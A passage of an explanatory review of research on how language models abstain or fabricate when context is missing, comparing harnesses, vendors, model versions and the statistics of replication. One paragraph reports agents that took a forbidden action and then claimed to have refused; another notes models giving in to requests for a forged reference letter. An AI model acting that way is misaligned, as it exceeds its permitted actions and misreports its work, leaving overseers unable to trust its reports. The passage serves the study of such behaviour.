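| GLM-5 | OpenClaw to OpenAI Agents SDK | 82.2% to 83.4% | 62.1% to 60.8% | 48.0% to 50.7% |

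The changes for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 are about as large as the usual variation between runs. Kimi's improvement on complete tasks is far larger than that variation, since its three runs in the original harness all scored between 62.0% and 64.2%. On the tasks that called for abstention, those runs scored between 52.1% and 57.5%, so 58.1% in the new harness is only slightly above their range. The new harness clearly helped Kimi finish tasks but may not have changed how well Kimi abstains.

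Opus had the largest change in abstention, 13 points, but its host also changed, from Bedrock in the original run to Anthropic's servers in the OpenClaw run. The host stayed the same for the other three models.

The caution clause experiment is another reason to suspect that the host affects behaviour. In that experiment, Opus stayed in Anthropic's harness but moved to Anthropic's servers, and with the mild clause it also acted less and abstained more. Either the clause and OpenClaw happen to have similar effects, or the move to Anthropic's servers contributed to both results. A run on those servers with the original harness and no clause would help separate these explanations, but Liu and colleagues do not report one.

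Evidence on ordinary task performance is mixed. DeepSeek tested its own model in eight configurations of six kinds of harness, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's abilities carried over well. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test of mobile app programming in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 tasks in one harness and six in another, so the sixfold difference rests on few solved tasks. Finishing tasks and noticing missing context are also separate abilities, so a harness that preserves the first could still change the second.

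### Can a fixed prompt solve the problem?

For a narrow use, none of this may matter in practice, because a company can write one careful prompt and keep it. With the added instruction, Haiku filled none of the gaps in Mohammadi's test, according to the main judge, and software that blocks unsupported answers could catch some of those that remain.

But a change elsewhere in the system, such as switching from free text to a form, can cancel a prompt's effect. Usman instructed models not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no data on people's reactions. In free text, in an earlier version of the task, this cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With the restrictive form, GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models still fabricated every time. The instruction cut Phi-4's rate from 100% to 0%, and Opus mostly refused with or without it. There were only ten attempts per model, but a drop from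 100% to 4% would still have been obvious.

According to Mohammadi, a 2026 study by Setiawan found that explicitly telling small models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading.

A model's behaviour may change even when the prompt stays the same and the temperature is 0. In Mohammadi's earlier runs, one case produced the same verdicts in nine of ten attempts on one day, and the opposite answer in all three attempts six days later. This is a single case with no known cause, but the first day's ten attempts alone would have made the behaviour look more stable than it was.

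Giving two models the same prompt can also make a comparison between them unfair. The strong caution clause helps Gemini 3 Flash and harms Opus, so Flash has an advantage if both models get the clause and Opus has one if neither does. If each model gets the prompt that suits it best, Flash leads by 62.9% to 59.1%, a much smaller gap than either shared prompt produces. That comparison still favours Flash somewhat, because its best prompt was written for this test. A company choosing between the models would need to tune a prompt for each on one set of its own tasks and compare the models on another set.

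## How vendors and successive model versions differ

Models that one vendor releases at about the same time often respond alike to missing information, but the resemblance can disappear within a year. Users often describe models by vendor, saying for example that Claude asks for clarification and Gemini guesses, but a company that chooses a vendor on this basis can't assume that each new model will behave like the last.

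### Vendor averages in AgentAbstain

The most direct evidence for a vendor style comes from AgentAbstain, for which Liu and colleagues averaged discrimination (*d*′) and criterion (*c*) by vendor. A higher *c* means a stronger tendency to act.

| Group | Mean *c* | Range of *c* | Mean *d*′ | Range of *d*′ | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.70 | 0.56–0.85 | 1.77 | 1.49–2.06 | 2 |
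| Open-weight | 0.51 | 0.35–0.76 | 1.32 | 1.27–1.44 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 0.25 | 0.04–0.54 | 1.32 | 0.99–1.78 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 0.20 | 0.01–0.29 | 1.61 | 1.46–1.73 | 3 |

Google's two models lean furthest towards acting, with the highest criteria of the 11 models from the three named vendors. If the criterion were unrelated to vendor, the chance of those two ranking highest would be 1 in 55. Liu and colleagues conclude that the threshold for acting is the clearest difference between vendors.

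The difference comes almost entirely from Google, though. Anthropic's and OpenAI's averages are only 0.05 apart, while OpenAI's models range from 0.04 for GPT-5 to 0.54 for GPT-4o, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.56. Both Google models belong to the Gemini 3 generation and ran only in Google's harness, so their high average could reflect the vendor, the generation or the harness.

The six open-weight models come from five vendors, including OpenAI, which makes GPT-OSS 120B. Their criteria vary about as much as those of OpenAI's six models in the table, and their *d*′ values vary much less. Sharing a vendor therefore did not make the OpenAI models more alike than the open-weight ones, although the open-weight models shared a harness.

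The averages also combine tasks with eight different reasons to abstain, and the pattern varies by reason. On the missing-parameter pairs, Anthropic's models got an average of 55% entirely right, Google's 52% and OpenAI's 49%. The gap between Google's two models was much wider, with Gemini 3 Flash at 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 69%. On the missing-tool pairs, the three Anthropic models scored similarly, from 80% to 86%, while OpenAI's ranged from 38% to 75%.

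In rare cases, an agent took a forbidden action and then claimed to have refused. OpenAI's six models account for 59 of the 115 runs where this happened, although they make up only 35% of the models tested. About 24 of the 59 came from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the problem may be largely limited to two neighbouring versions.

### Families of open-weight models

In the RIKER tests, which ask about facts missing from documents, Roig found that a model's family (a vendor's series of models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen) predicts fabrication better than its size does. Comparisons between models of similar size support this. The table gives each model's lowest fabrication rate across the temperatures tested, with about 32,000 tokens of documents.

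| Size (billions of parameters) | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 27% (Qwen3 8B) |
| 70 to 72 | 50% (Llama 3.1 70B) | 21% (Qwen 2.5 72B) |
| 405 to 480 | 27% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 12% (Qwen3 Coder 480B) |

Model family accounts for about 64% of the variation in these rates across all 35 models, as calculated from Roig's results. Random groups of the same sizes would account for about 15% on average. This is the strongest evidence that vendors differ in how their models treat missing information.

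Some of the 64% is an effect of size, because the GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek models are all large and IBM's three Granite models are all small. Fabrication rates also vary more within families than Roig's summary suggests. GLM models range from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 16.3% for GLM 4.7, although he describes their rates as low throughout. The 16 Qwen models average 27% but range from 7% to 57%.

### Manner under pressure

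The largest comparison of vendors examines a related behaviour, which is how models respond when a user keeps pushing. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models from 13 vendors. In one scene the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54, and in another the user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take. Each scene has four turns, and every model went through it twice. Six language models then labelled whether the tested model held its position or gave in, and which of 17 manners it showed, such as naming the user's feelings or warning of the consequences.

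Six of the 17 manners differed clearly by vendor. In the three original scenes, the vendor accounted for 43% to 59% of the variation between models in these six, compared with an average of about 16% when Parikh shuffled the vendor labels. Four of the six differed by vendor again in six new scenes, for which Parikh had registered his predictions in advance. In the original scenes, Anthropic's models named the user's feelings in 77% of conversations, compared with an average of 41% for all models. OpenAI's models warned the user in 16% of conversations, compared with 38% for all models. Google's models cited their own rules or their nature as an AI in 37%, compared with 12% for all models.

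These scenes leave out no context, so they are only indirect evidence about abstention. The closest counterpart to abstaining is whether a model holds its position, which depended mainly on how recent the model was. The vendor had no statistically significant effect in the original scenes (p = 0.077). It had a significant effect in the new scenes, but much of that effect came from a single scene, about a nursing student who wants to drop out to run an online shop.

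If missing information has a similar effect, knowing a model's vendor would help more in predicting how it words a question to the user than in predicting whether it asks one.

### ArcticAbstain

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a vendor style. It gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on research papers about the Arctic, without showing them the papers. Each question had five options, one of which was "I abstain from answering". One version of each question included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. Each model answered each version three times at high reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model do more work before it replies, for a total of 9,312 responses.

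The last column of the table is calculated from the published scores. It gives the share of responses in which the model chose the right answer when that answer was among the options.

| Model | Abstained, answer present | Abstained, answer removed | Increase (points) | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 | 57% |
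| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 | 31% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 | 34% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 | 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 | 52% |

OpenAI's three models include both the most and the least cautious of those tested. When the right answer was present, Terra never abstained, while Astra abstained 63% of the time. Wilcox and colleagues conclude that a model's family is not enough to describe how it abstains.

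The Claude models cluster at 36% to 49%, and the Gemini models at about 6%. But the Claude models belong to one generation, and the Gemini models are neighbouring versions from one product line. OpenAI's Sol and Terra, which also share a generation, behaved almost identically, but both differed greatly from the newer Astra. The results therefore fit a style specific to a vendor's current generation at least as well as a style common to all the vendor's models.

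In ArcticAbstain, removing the right answer increased abstention by only 5.05 points on average. After a correction for testing eight models, the increase was statistically significant only for Fable 5.1 and Astra. Discrimination (*d*′) ranged from 0.06 for Sonnet 5 to 0.31 for Astra, excluding Sol and Terra, which abstained too rarely for a reliable estimate. The lowest *d*′ in AgentAbstain was 0.99. The abstention rates in ArcticAbstain therefore mostly reflect how readily a model abstains, and only slightly whether it notices that the answer is missing.

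A model can detect that the right option is missing only if it can identify the right answer, which helps to explain why abstention rates rose so little. But the increases were smaller than this limit alone would produce. Astra chose the right answer in 34% of responses when it was available, yet its abstention rate rose by only 11 points when it was not. If their other choices stayed the same, Astra replaced about two-thirds of its right answers with wrong ones, and Sol replaced nearly all of its own.

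Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false if the right answer was on the list, which makes Astra look worse than it is. Abstaining is reasonable when a model cannot identify an obscure finding. When the right answer was listed, Sol was right in 58% of responses and wrong in 42%, while Astra was right in 34% and wrong in 3%. If each right answer added one point and each wrong answer subtracted one, Astra would score 31 points per 100 questions and Sol 16.

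Language models wrote and verified ArcticAbstain's questions, and no expert checked them. The tested models saw only one prompt, which explicitly offered the option to abstain. This may have encouraged some of them to abstain, as it did in Rath's experiments. Wilcox and colleagues also pooled the three trials without reporting how often the trials agreed, so the results show average rates but not how stable individual decisions were.

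### Guess rates on AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of factual questions, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. As in the birthday example, the model's memory lacks the information it needs. An AI agent wrote the questions from reliable sources, and the score is designed to reward abstaining over guessing wrongly. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly, so "guess rate" is a clearer name.

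Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a guess rate of 59% at maximum effort. In October it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. On these figures, Google's models are by far the most likely to abstain, although in AgentAbstain Google's models showed the strongest tendency to act.

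Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a lower figure for Carbon on a revised version of the test. The two figures probably come from different effort settings, which Voss does not mention. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranks Carbon at medium effort as having the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Argon at high effort (4%) and a small model called LFM3-1.7B (8%). A rate of 11% for Carbon at high effort is compatible with this list. If both figures come from the revised test, raising the effort from medium to high nearly tripled Carbon's guess rate.

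Voss also describes the model as hallucinating 4.2% of the time, which misreads the measure. According to the same article, Carbon answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. A guess rate of 4.2% on the remaining 55% would mean that it answers at most 2.3% of all questions incorrectly.

The first version of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI later changed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for the same model. Variation of a few points cannot explain a gap of 47 points, so the two companies must be measuring different things under the same name.

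### Why the two tests rank vendors differently

In ArcticAbstain, an OpenAI model appears the most cautious and Google's models appear inclined to guess, but the autumn results from AA-Omniscience suggest the reverse. A ranking of vendors based on a few of their models may therefore not hold for their other models. The contrast does not prove that any one model behaves inconsistently, because the tests use different tasks and mostly different models.

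Three models appear in both tests, assuming "ChatGPT Astra" is GPT-6 Astra. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.6 Sol had a guess rate of 92%, Claude Fable 5.1 about 73% and Astra 51%. In ArcticAbstain, when no right answer was available, they chose a wrong option instead of abstaining in 98%, 53% and 26% of responses respectively. The models rank in the same order on both tests, although this would happen by chance one time in six. This suggests the vendor rankings differ mainly because the tests include different Gemini models, and less because the tasks differ.

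Earlier results from AA-Omniscience support this explanation. The table lists each vendor's models roughly in order of release.

| Vendor | Model | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 88% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 91% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 50% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 4% (medium effort), 11% (high) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% |
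| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 51% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | about 73% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% |

The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 come from *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, and the rate for Gemini 3 Flash comes from TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a fall of 38 points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates for the two Fable models follow from their accuracy and net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it answered 12% of the questions wrongly, out of the 21% it did not get right. The same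 calculation for Fable 5.1 uses an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

Small differences in this table mean little because the effort settings vary and, in October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. A change in accuracy also changes which questions count towards the guess rate, since a model that knows more is left with harder questions. These factors are unlikely to explain a fall from about 90% to 4%.

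Gemini models tended to guess for most of a year, until Gemini 4, which had some of the lowest guess rates of any model. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash guessed on about nine in ten of the questions they could not answer correctly, and Google's models had the highest criteria in AgentAbstain. Later Gemini 3 models rarely abstained in ArcticAbstain, and Gemini 3.5 Flash came last in Afrasyab's medical conversations under the original judge.

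The vendor with the most cautious models has changed repeatedly. When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead in the overall score to its low guess rate. By spring 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest guess rate Artificial Analysis listed, at 17%. By autumn, Google had the most cautious models.

Guess rates for Anthropic's models have changed less, from 48% for Sonnet 4.5 to 50% for Opus 5.5, with the Fable models somewhat higher. Anthropic's models differ much more on other tests. In Usman's test, the share of invented reactions in free text ranged from 0% for Opus 4.8 to 98% for Sonnet 4.6. Models that behave similarly when one kind of information is missing may therefore behave differently when another kind is missing, even if they are current models from the same vendor.

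### What changes between versions

A new version can change how readily a model abstains, how well it detects missing context, or both. AgentAbstain separates these effects for two upgrades in which the old and new models ran in the same harness. The table gives the rates of correct abstention (H) and false abstention (F), calculated from the published *d*′ and *c*.

| Upgrade | *d*′ | *c* | H | F |
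|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro | 1.27 to 1.32 | 0.49 to 0.76 | 56% to 46% | 13% to 8% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 1.37 to 1.78 | 0.13 to 0.47 | 71% to 66% | 21% to 9% |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro is hardly better than its predecessor at telling complete tasks from incomplete ones, but it acts more readily on both. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in *c* is 0.14 to 0.41, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. A user would get fewer unnecessary questions from V4 Pro and more actions based on guesses. Liu and colleagues suggest that training that rewards action could produce this pattern, though they had no access to the training.

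GPT-5.5 also moved towards acting, but it got better at detecting gaps. H fell to 66% and F to 9%. If its *d*′ had stayed at 1.37 while the threshold moved, H would have fallen further, to about 59%, and F only to about 12%. Judged by correct abstentions alone, this upgrade would look like a step backwards.

The criterion stayed between 0.04 and 0.19 across GPT-5, GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, then jumped to 0.47 in the next release. Someone who had tested only the first four versions could reasonably have described OpenAI's models as close to neutral, but that description would not have fit the next one.

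Liu and colleagues also say that discrimination improves across generations of Claude and Gemini. But their Claude series is Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and their Gemini series is Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each series moves from a smaller, cheaper model to a larger one, so the improvement may come from size. Only the OpenAI and DeepSeek series come closer to comparing a model with its replacement.

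Newer versions do not always fabricate less. In RIKER, the lowest fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens rose from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 7.0% for GLM 4.6 and 16.3% for GLM 4.7. At 128,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 fabricated slightly less than GLM 4.6 (10.4% against 13.8%), so the effect of an upgrade can depend on the length of the documents. Alibaba's revision of Qwen3 4B cut the rate at 32,000 tokens from 57% to 25% without changing the model's size.

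Behaviour that has been consistent across several models can also change with one release. In Parikh's scenes, every Anthropic model from the 4.5 generation onwards held its position in every conversation until Opus 5.5, which gave in on both runs of the nursing-school scene and once when a user wanted a reference letter in a former manager's name. With only two runs per scene, this is weak evidence of a lasting change.

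Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a change. The lowest RIKER fabrication rate fell only from 6.6% to 5.1% between MiniMax M2 and M2.1, but from 26.5% to 6.4% between DeepSeek V3 and V3.1. On AA-Omniscience, the guess rate fell by 38 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, nearly as much as it did between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

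## How much replication a claim about this behaviour needs

Three runs of GPT-5.5 on AgentAbstain are enough to show that its average hardly moves, but far too few to show that it will always ask for one particular booking code. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, argues that the evidence should grow with the ambition of the claim. For missing context, each kind of claim requires a test that varies something different:

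| Claim | What the test has to vary |
|---|---|
| The model will ask for the booking code in this request | Runs of that request |
| The model fabricates on 10% of incomplete requests | Items, with a few runs of each |
| Model A fabricates less often than model B | Shared items, runs and judges |
| One vendor's models abstain more readily | Models, tasks and at least one later release |
| The next version will behave the same way | Versions |

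### The error in an average rate

An average rate is uncertain for two reasons. Items differ in how likely the model is to abstain on them, which is the between-item variance, and the outcome on a single item can change from run to run, which is the within-item variance. For *n* items with *k* runs each,

variance of the average = (between-item variance + within-item variance / *k*) / *n*

The square root of this is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average.

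GPT-5.5's pass counts over three runs of each of the 253 abstention tasks give both variances. The model passed some runs and failed others on 41 tasks. Each of those tasks has a sample variance of one third and the rest have zero, so the average within-item variance is 41/(3 × 253) = 0.054. The pass rates of the individual tasks have a variance of 0.193. This includes a third of the within-item variance, and subtracting that leaves a between-item variance of 0.175.

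The table applies the formula to GPT-5.5 and to Kimi K2.5, whose two variances are both about 0.124. It gives the standard error in percentage points.

| Design | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Three runs | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited runs | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Twice as many tasks, one run | 2.1 | 2.2 |

For GPT-5.5, running each task three times cuts the standard error by about 8%. Doubling the number of tasks cuts it by 29% and needs fewer runs in total. Repetition helps more for Kimi because its decisions flip more often, but even unlimited runs of each task would only match the effect of doubling the number of tasks.

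Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found much the same in programming. They ran 16 models five times on 99 problems and calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. They used a temperature of 0.3, and higher temperatures could make repetition more useful.

Repeating runs makes more sense when new items are expensive. If creating and checking an item costs *r* times as much as a run, the best number of runs per item, according to Zhou and colleagues, is the square root of *r* × within-item variance / between-item variance. At *r* = 30, this gives three runs for GPT-5.5 and five or six for Kimi. Estimating the two variances requires more than one run, so a pilot with two or three runs is worthwhile in any case.

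This analysis treats the items as a sample from a larger population of requests. A company that cares only about a fixed list of 253 tasks can leave out the between-item variance. Its standard error for GPT-5.5 is then 1.5 points with one run and 0.8 with three, and only more runs can reduce it.

Repeating a test on the same questions can make a rate look far more certain than it is. Afrasyab ran Claude Opus 4.8 five times on 50 medical exam questions with the right answer deleted. In each run, the model chose one of the remaining wrong options on 26–28% of the questions. On a set of 300 questions, the rate was 15.7%. The five runs measured the rate on the 50 questions precisely, but those questions were harder than most.

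### Why repeated runs are not extra items

Three runs of 253 tasks produce 759 outcomes, but the three outcomes for each task are not independent. Treating them as independent, a mistake called pseudoreplication, would give a standard error of 1.7 points for GPT-5.5 instead of the correct 2.8.

The size of the error from pooling runs depends on ρ, the share of the total variance that is between items. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, which multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of runs per item. GPT-5.5's ρ is 0.76, the same as its kappa, so the variance is 2.5 times the pooled estimate. In the programming test, which had five runs per problem, pooling made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been.

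A simple way to avoid this is to resample by task. A program draws 253 tasks at random from the 253, allowing repeats, and takes all three runs of each task it draws. It calculates the average, repeats the process thousands of times, and uses the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this for any group of related observations.

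A group often contains more than one item. The complete and incomplete versions of an AgentAbstain task belong in one group, as do several questions about one document. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. ArcticAbstain's 9,312 responses come from only 194 questions, so they are not all independent either.

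### Predicting one request

Testing more tasks makes an average more precise, but GPT-5.5's average combines tasks it always passed, tasks it never passed and tasks it sometimes passed. Only running a task repeatedly shows which group it belongs to.

Even one run is informative. When GPT-5.5 abstained correctly on a task in one run, the chance that it did so again in another was 92%, calculated from the pass counts. For Kimi, the chance was 77%. After two correct abstentions, the chance of a third was 95% for GPT-5.5 and 85% for Kimi.

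*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports similar figures for safety refusals. One response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 responses on 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three responses matched that majority on 95%. These figures are slightly too high because the sampled responses were also counted among the 20.

Such percentages are averages over many tasks. A bank that needs a guarantee about one specific payment request can't assume the request is typical, so it has to run that request many times. If the model fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper 95% limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is fairly large. This is the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

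After three runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%. The upper limit falls to 26% after 10 such runs, 10% after 30, and 1% after 300. Establishing a very low limit takes an impractical number of runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

The rule also applies to average rates if each trial is a different item. A model that never fabricates on 100 items, run once each, has an average fabrication rate of at most about 3% on items of that kind. Running the same 100 items three times does not lower the limit to 1%, because the repeat runs are not independent items. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented nothing in 40 attempts at Usman's restrictive form, so its rate could still be as high as 7% even if the attempts were independent.

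### Comparing two models

In the medical study, the GPT-5.5 judge failed 6% of Claude Opus 4.8's replies and 14% of GPT-5.5's. Suppose these are the true rates. The number of prompts needed per model to detect the difference is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.06 and 0.14, the result is 7.85 × 0.1768 / 0.0064, or about 217 prompts. The study had 50, which gives a power of about 27%.

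The formula assumes that each model gets its own random sample of prompts. In the study both models answered the same 50, which reduces the number of prompts needed because a hard prompt affects both. About 170 shared prompts would be enough if GPT-5.5 also failed half of the prompts that Opus failed, and about 100 if it failed all of them.

The four models in the medical study tended to fail on the same prompts. By the panel's majority verdict, 26 of the 50 prompts caused no failures in any model, whereas about 15 would be expected if the failures were unrelated. Fifty prompts would still be too few to distinguish the two models with failure rates of 6% and 14%. Even if their failures overlapped completely, the two would differ on only four prompts, and all four differences would favour the same model by chance one time in eight. Afrasyab recommends a new sample of about 150–200 prompts.

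Repeated runs help more when comparing two models than when estimating one model's average score. When two models answer the same items, much of the variance between items cancels out, but the randomness in each model's runs does not. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this randomness usually accounts for more of the remaining error than the choice of questions does. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis does not pair their answers by question. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

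Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tie on AgentAbstain, but Liu and colleagues found 35 pairs that only Gemini got entirely right and 36 that only Opus did, out of 251. With that much disagreement, detecting a true difference of five points would take about 890 pairs with one run per model. If both models vary as much between runs as GPT-5.5 does, that variation accounts for almost half of the variance in the difference between their scores. Three runs of each would then cut the standard error of the difference by about 17%, twice the reduction for GPT-5.5's average alone.

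### Judges and prompt wording

The calculation that gave 217 prompts does not account for a change of judge. In the medical study, the gap between Opus and GPT-5.5 was 8 points with GPT-5.5 as judge and 28 with Gemini. More prompts would make each figure more precise but would not bring the two closer together.

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates a separate variance for each source of error, such as items, judges, prompt wordings and runs. Averaging over more judges reduces the error from judges, and the same holds for wordings. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) applied the theory to 350,000 judgments of open-ended answers. On one popular set of questions, two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77. With a single judge, no number of questions was enough to reach a slightly higher reliability target.

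The limit depends on how the judge works. When Anand asked judges to choose the better of two answers, their disagreement nearly disappeared, although an answer won 8.6 points more often when it came first. These numbers may not apply to classifying replies as fabrication or abstention, which is a different task from scoring replies or choosing between them. Researchers can estimate judge disagreement in their own test by having several judges label the same saved replies.

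In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured the sources of error in a test of whether replies were safe. Terms involving the judge accounted for 73% of the variance, and the wording of the judge's prompt alone for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings halved the standard error but required nine times as many judgments. Adding two more wordings and repeating every judgment eight times raised the number of judgments to 120 times the original, for a further gain of only 5%.

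Wording probably matters more when the prompt goes to the tested model, since a short instruction can change the model's abstention rate by tens of points. Psychologists distinguish test-retest reliability, which is agreement when the same question is repeated, from parallel-forms reliability, which is agreement between paraphrases of a question. GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.76 measures the first kind. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, was very sensitive to Kumaran's paraphrases.

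*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses a worked example with simulated data to show how misleading test-retest reliability can be. Repeated ratings by one model with one prompt agreed at 0.93, but the reliability of a single rating was 0.74 when the calculation also accounted for variation across prompts and rater models. Five repeats raised it only to 0.78, whereas four ratings from two models with two prompts each raised it to 0.88. Because the data are simulated, these figures illustrate the method and do not indicate what real tests would find.

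Test-retest reliability also varies between models. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) asked three models to predict people's answers to two survey questions about vaccines, with ten runs each. Agreement between runs was at least 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini. Some models may therefore need more runs than others.

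### Many comparisons at once

AgentAbstain's 17 models form 136 pairs. If all the models were equally good and a researcher tested every pair at the usual 5% level, about seven pairs would appear to differ by chance, and reporting only those seven would be misleading.

Two corrections for multiple tests are common, and *evalci* applies either one to all pairs, including those that don't interest the researcher. Holm's method limits the chance of any false finding. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping when a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. In the vaccine survey study, ten of 24 effects on agreement were significant before correction, seven after a correction of the less strict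 kind, and five after a strict one.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also increases the sample a study needs. Four models form six pairs, and dividing the 5% false-positive risk equally among them raises the requirement in the medical example from 217 independent prompts per model to about 335. Researchers can reduce the required sample by choosing a few comparisons in advance. They can also first test whether the models differ at all, using the repeated-measures analysis that *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes.

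### Vendors and future versions

For a claim about a vendor, the sample size is the number of models tested, and asking thousands of extra questions cannot make up for having only two or three models. Suppose all three of one vendor's models abstain more often than all three of another's. Chance alone would separate the two groups this completely, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time. With four models each, this falls to 3%, so a claim based on ranking alone needs at least about four models per vendor. Four models from the same generation provide less evidence than four independent ones because they share much of their training.

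Standard significance tests give too many false positives when the sample contains few models. According to *GYROval*, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8–12% with samples of 11 to 20 models.

A claim about a vendor's models needs tests on several tasks, because Google's models appeared prone to guessing in AgentAbstain but cautious on AA-Omniscience. It also needs a test of at least one later release against a prediction made before that release came out. Otherwise, the pattern may be specific to one generation of models. A claim about only three named models needs less replication. A buyer choosing between them can compare those three and ignore the rest of each vendor's range, which Kishore calls treating the models as fixed.

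Forecasts about the next version are even weaker. OpenAI's six models in AgentAbstain have a mean criterion (*c*) of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.21. If the next model came from the same normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for its criterion would run from about −0.3 to 0.8. That range includes 16 of the 17 models tested, with every vendor represented, so knowing that a model comes from OpenAI barely helps predict how readily it will abstain.

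Finding no difference between a new version of a model and the old one isn't enough to show that they behave alike, since a small test would usually find none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a better procedure, which fixes in advance how large a change would matter and compares two samples from the same model to see how much they differ when nothing has changed.

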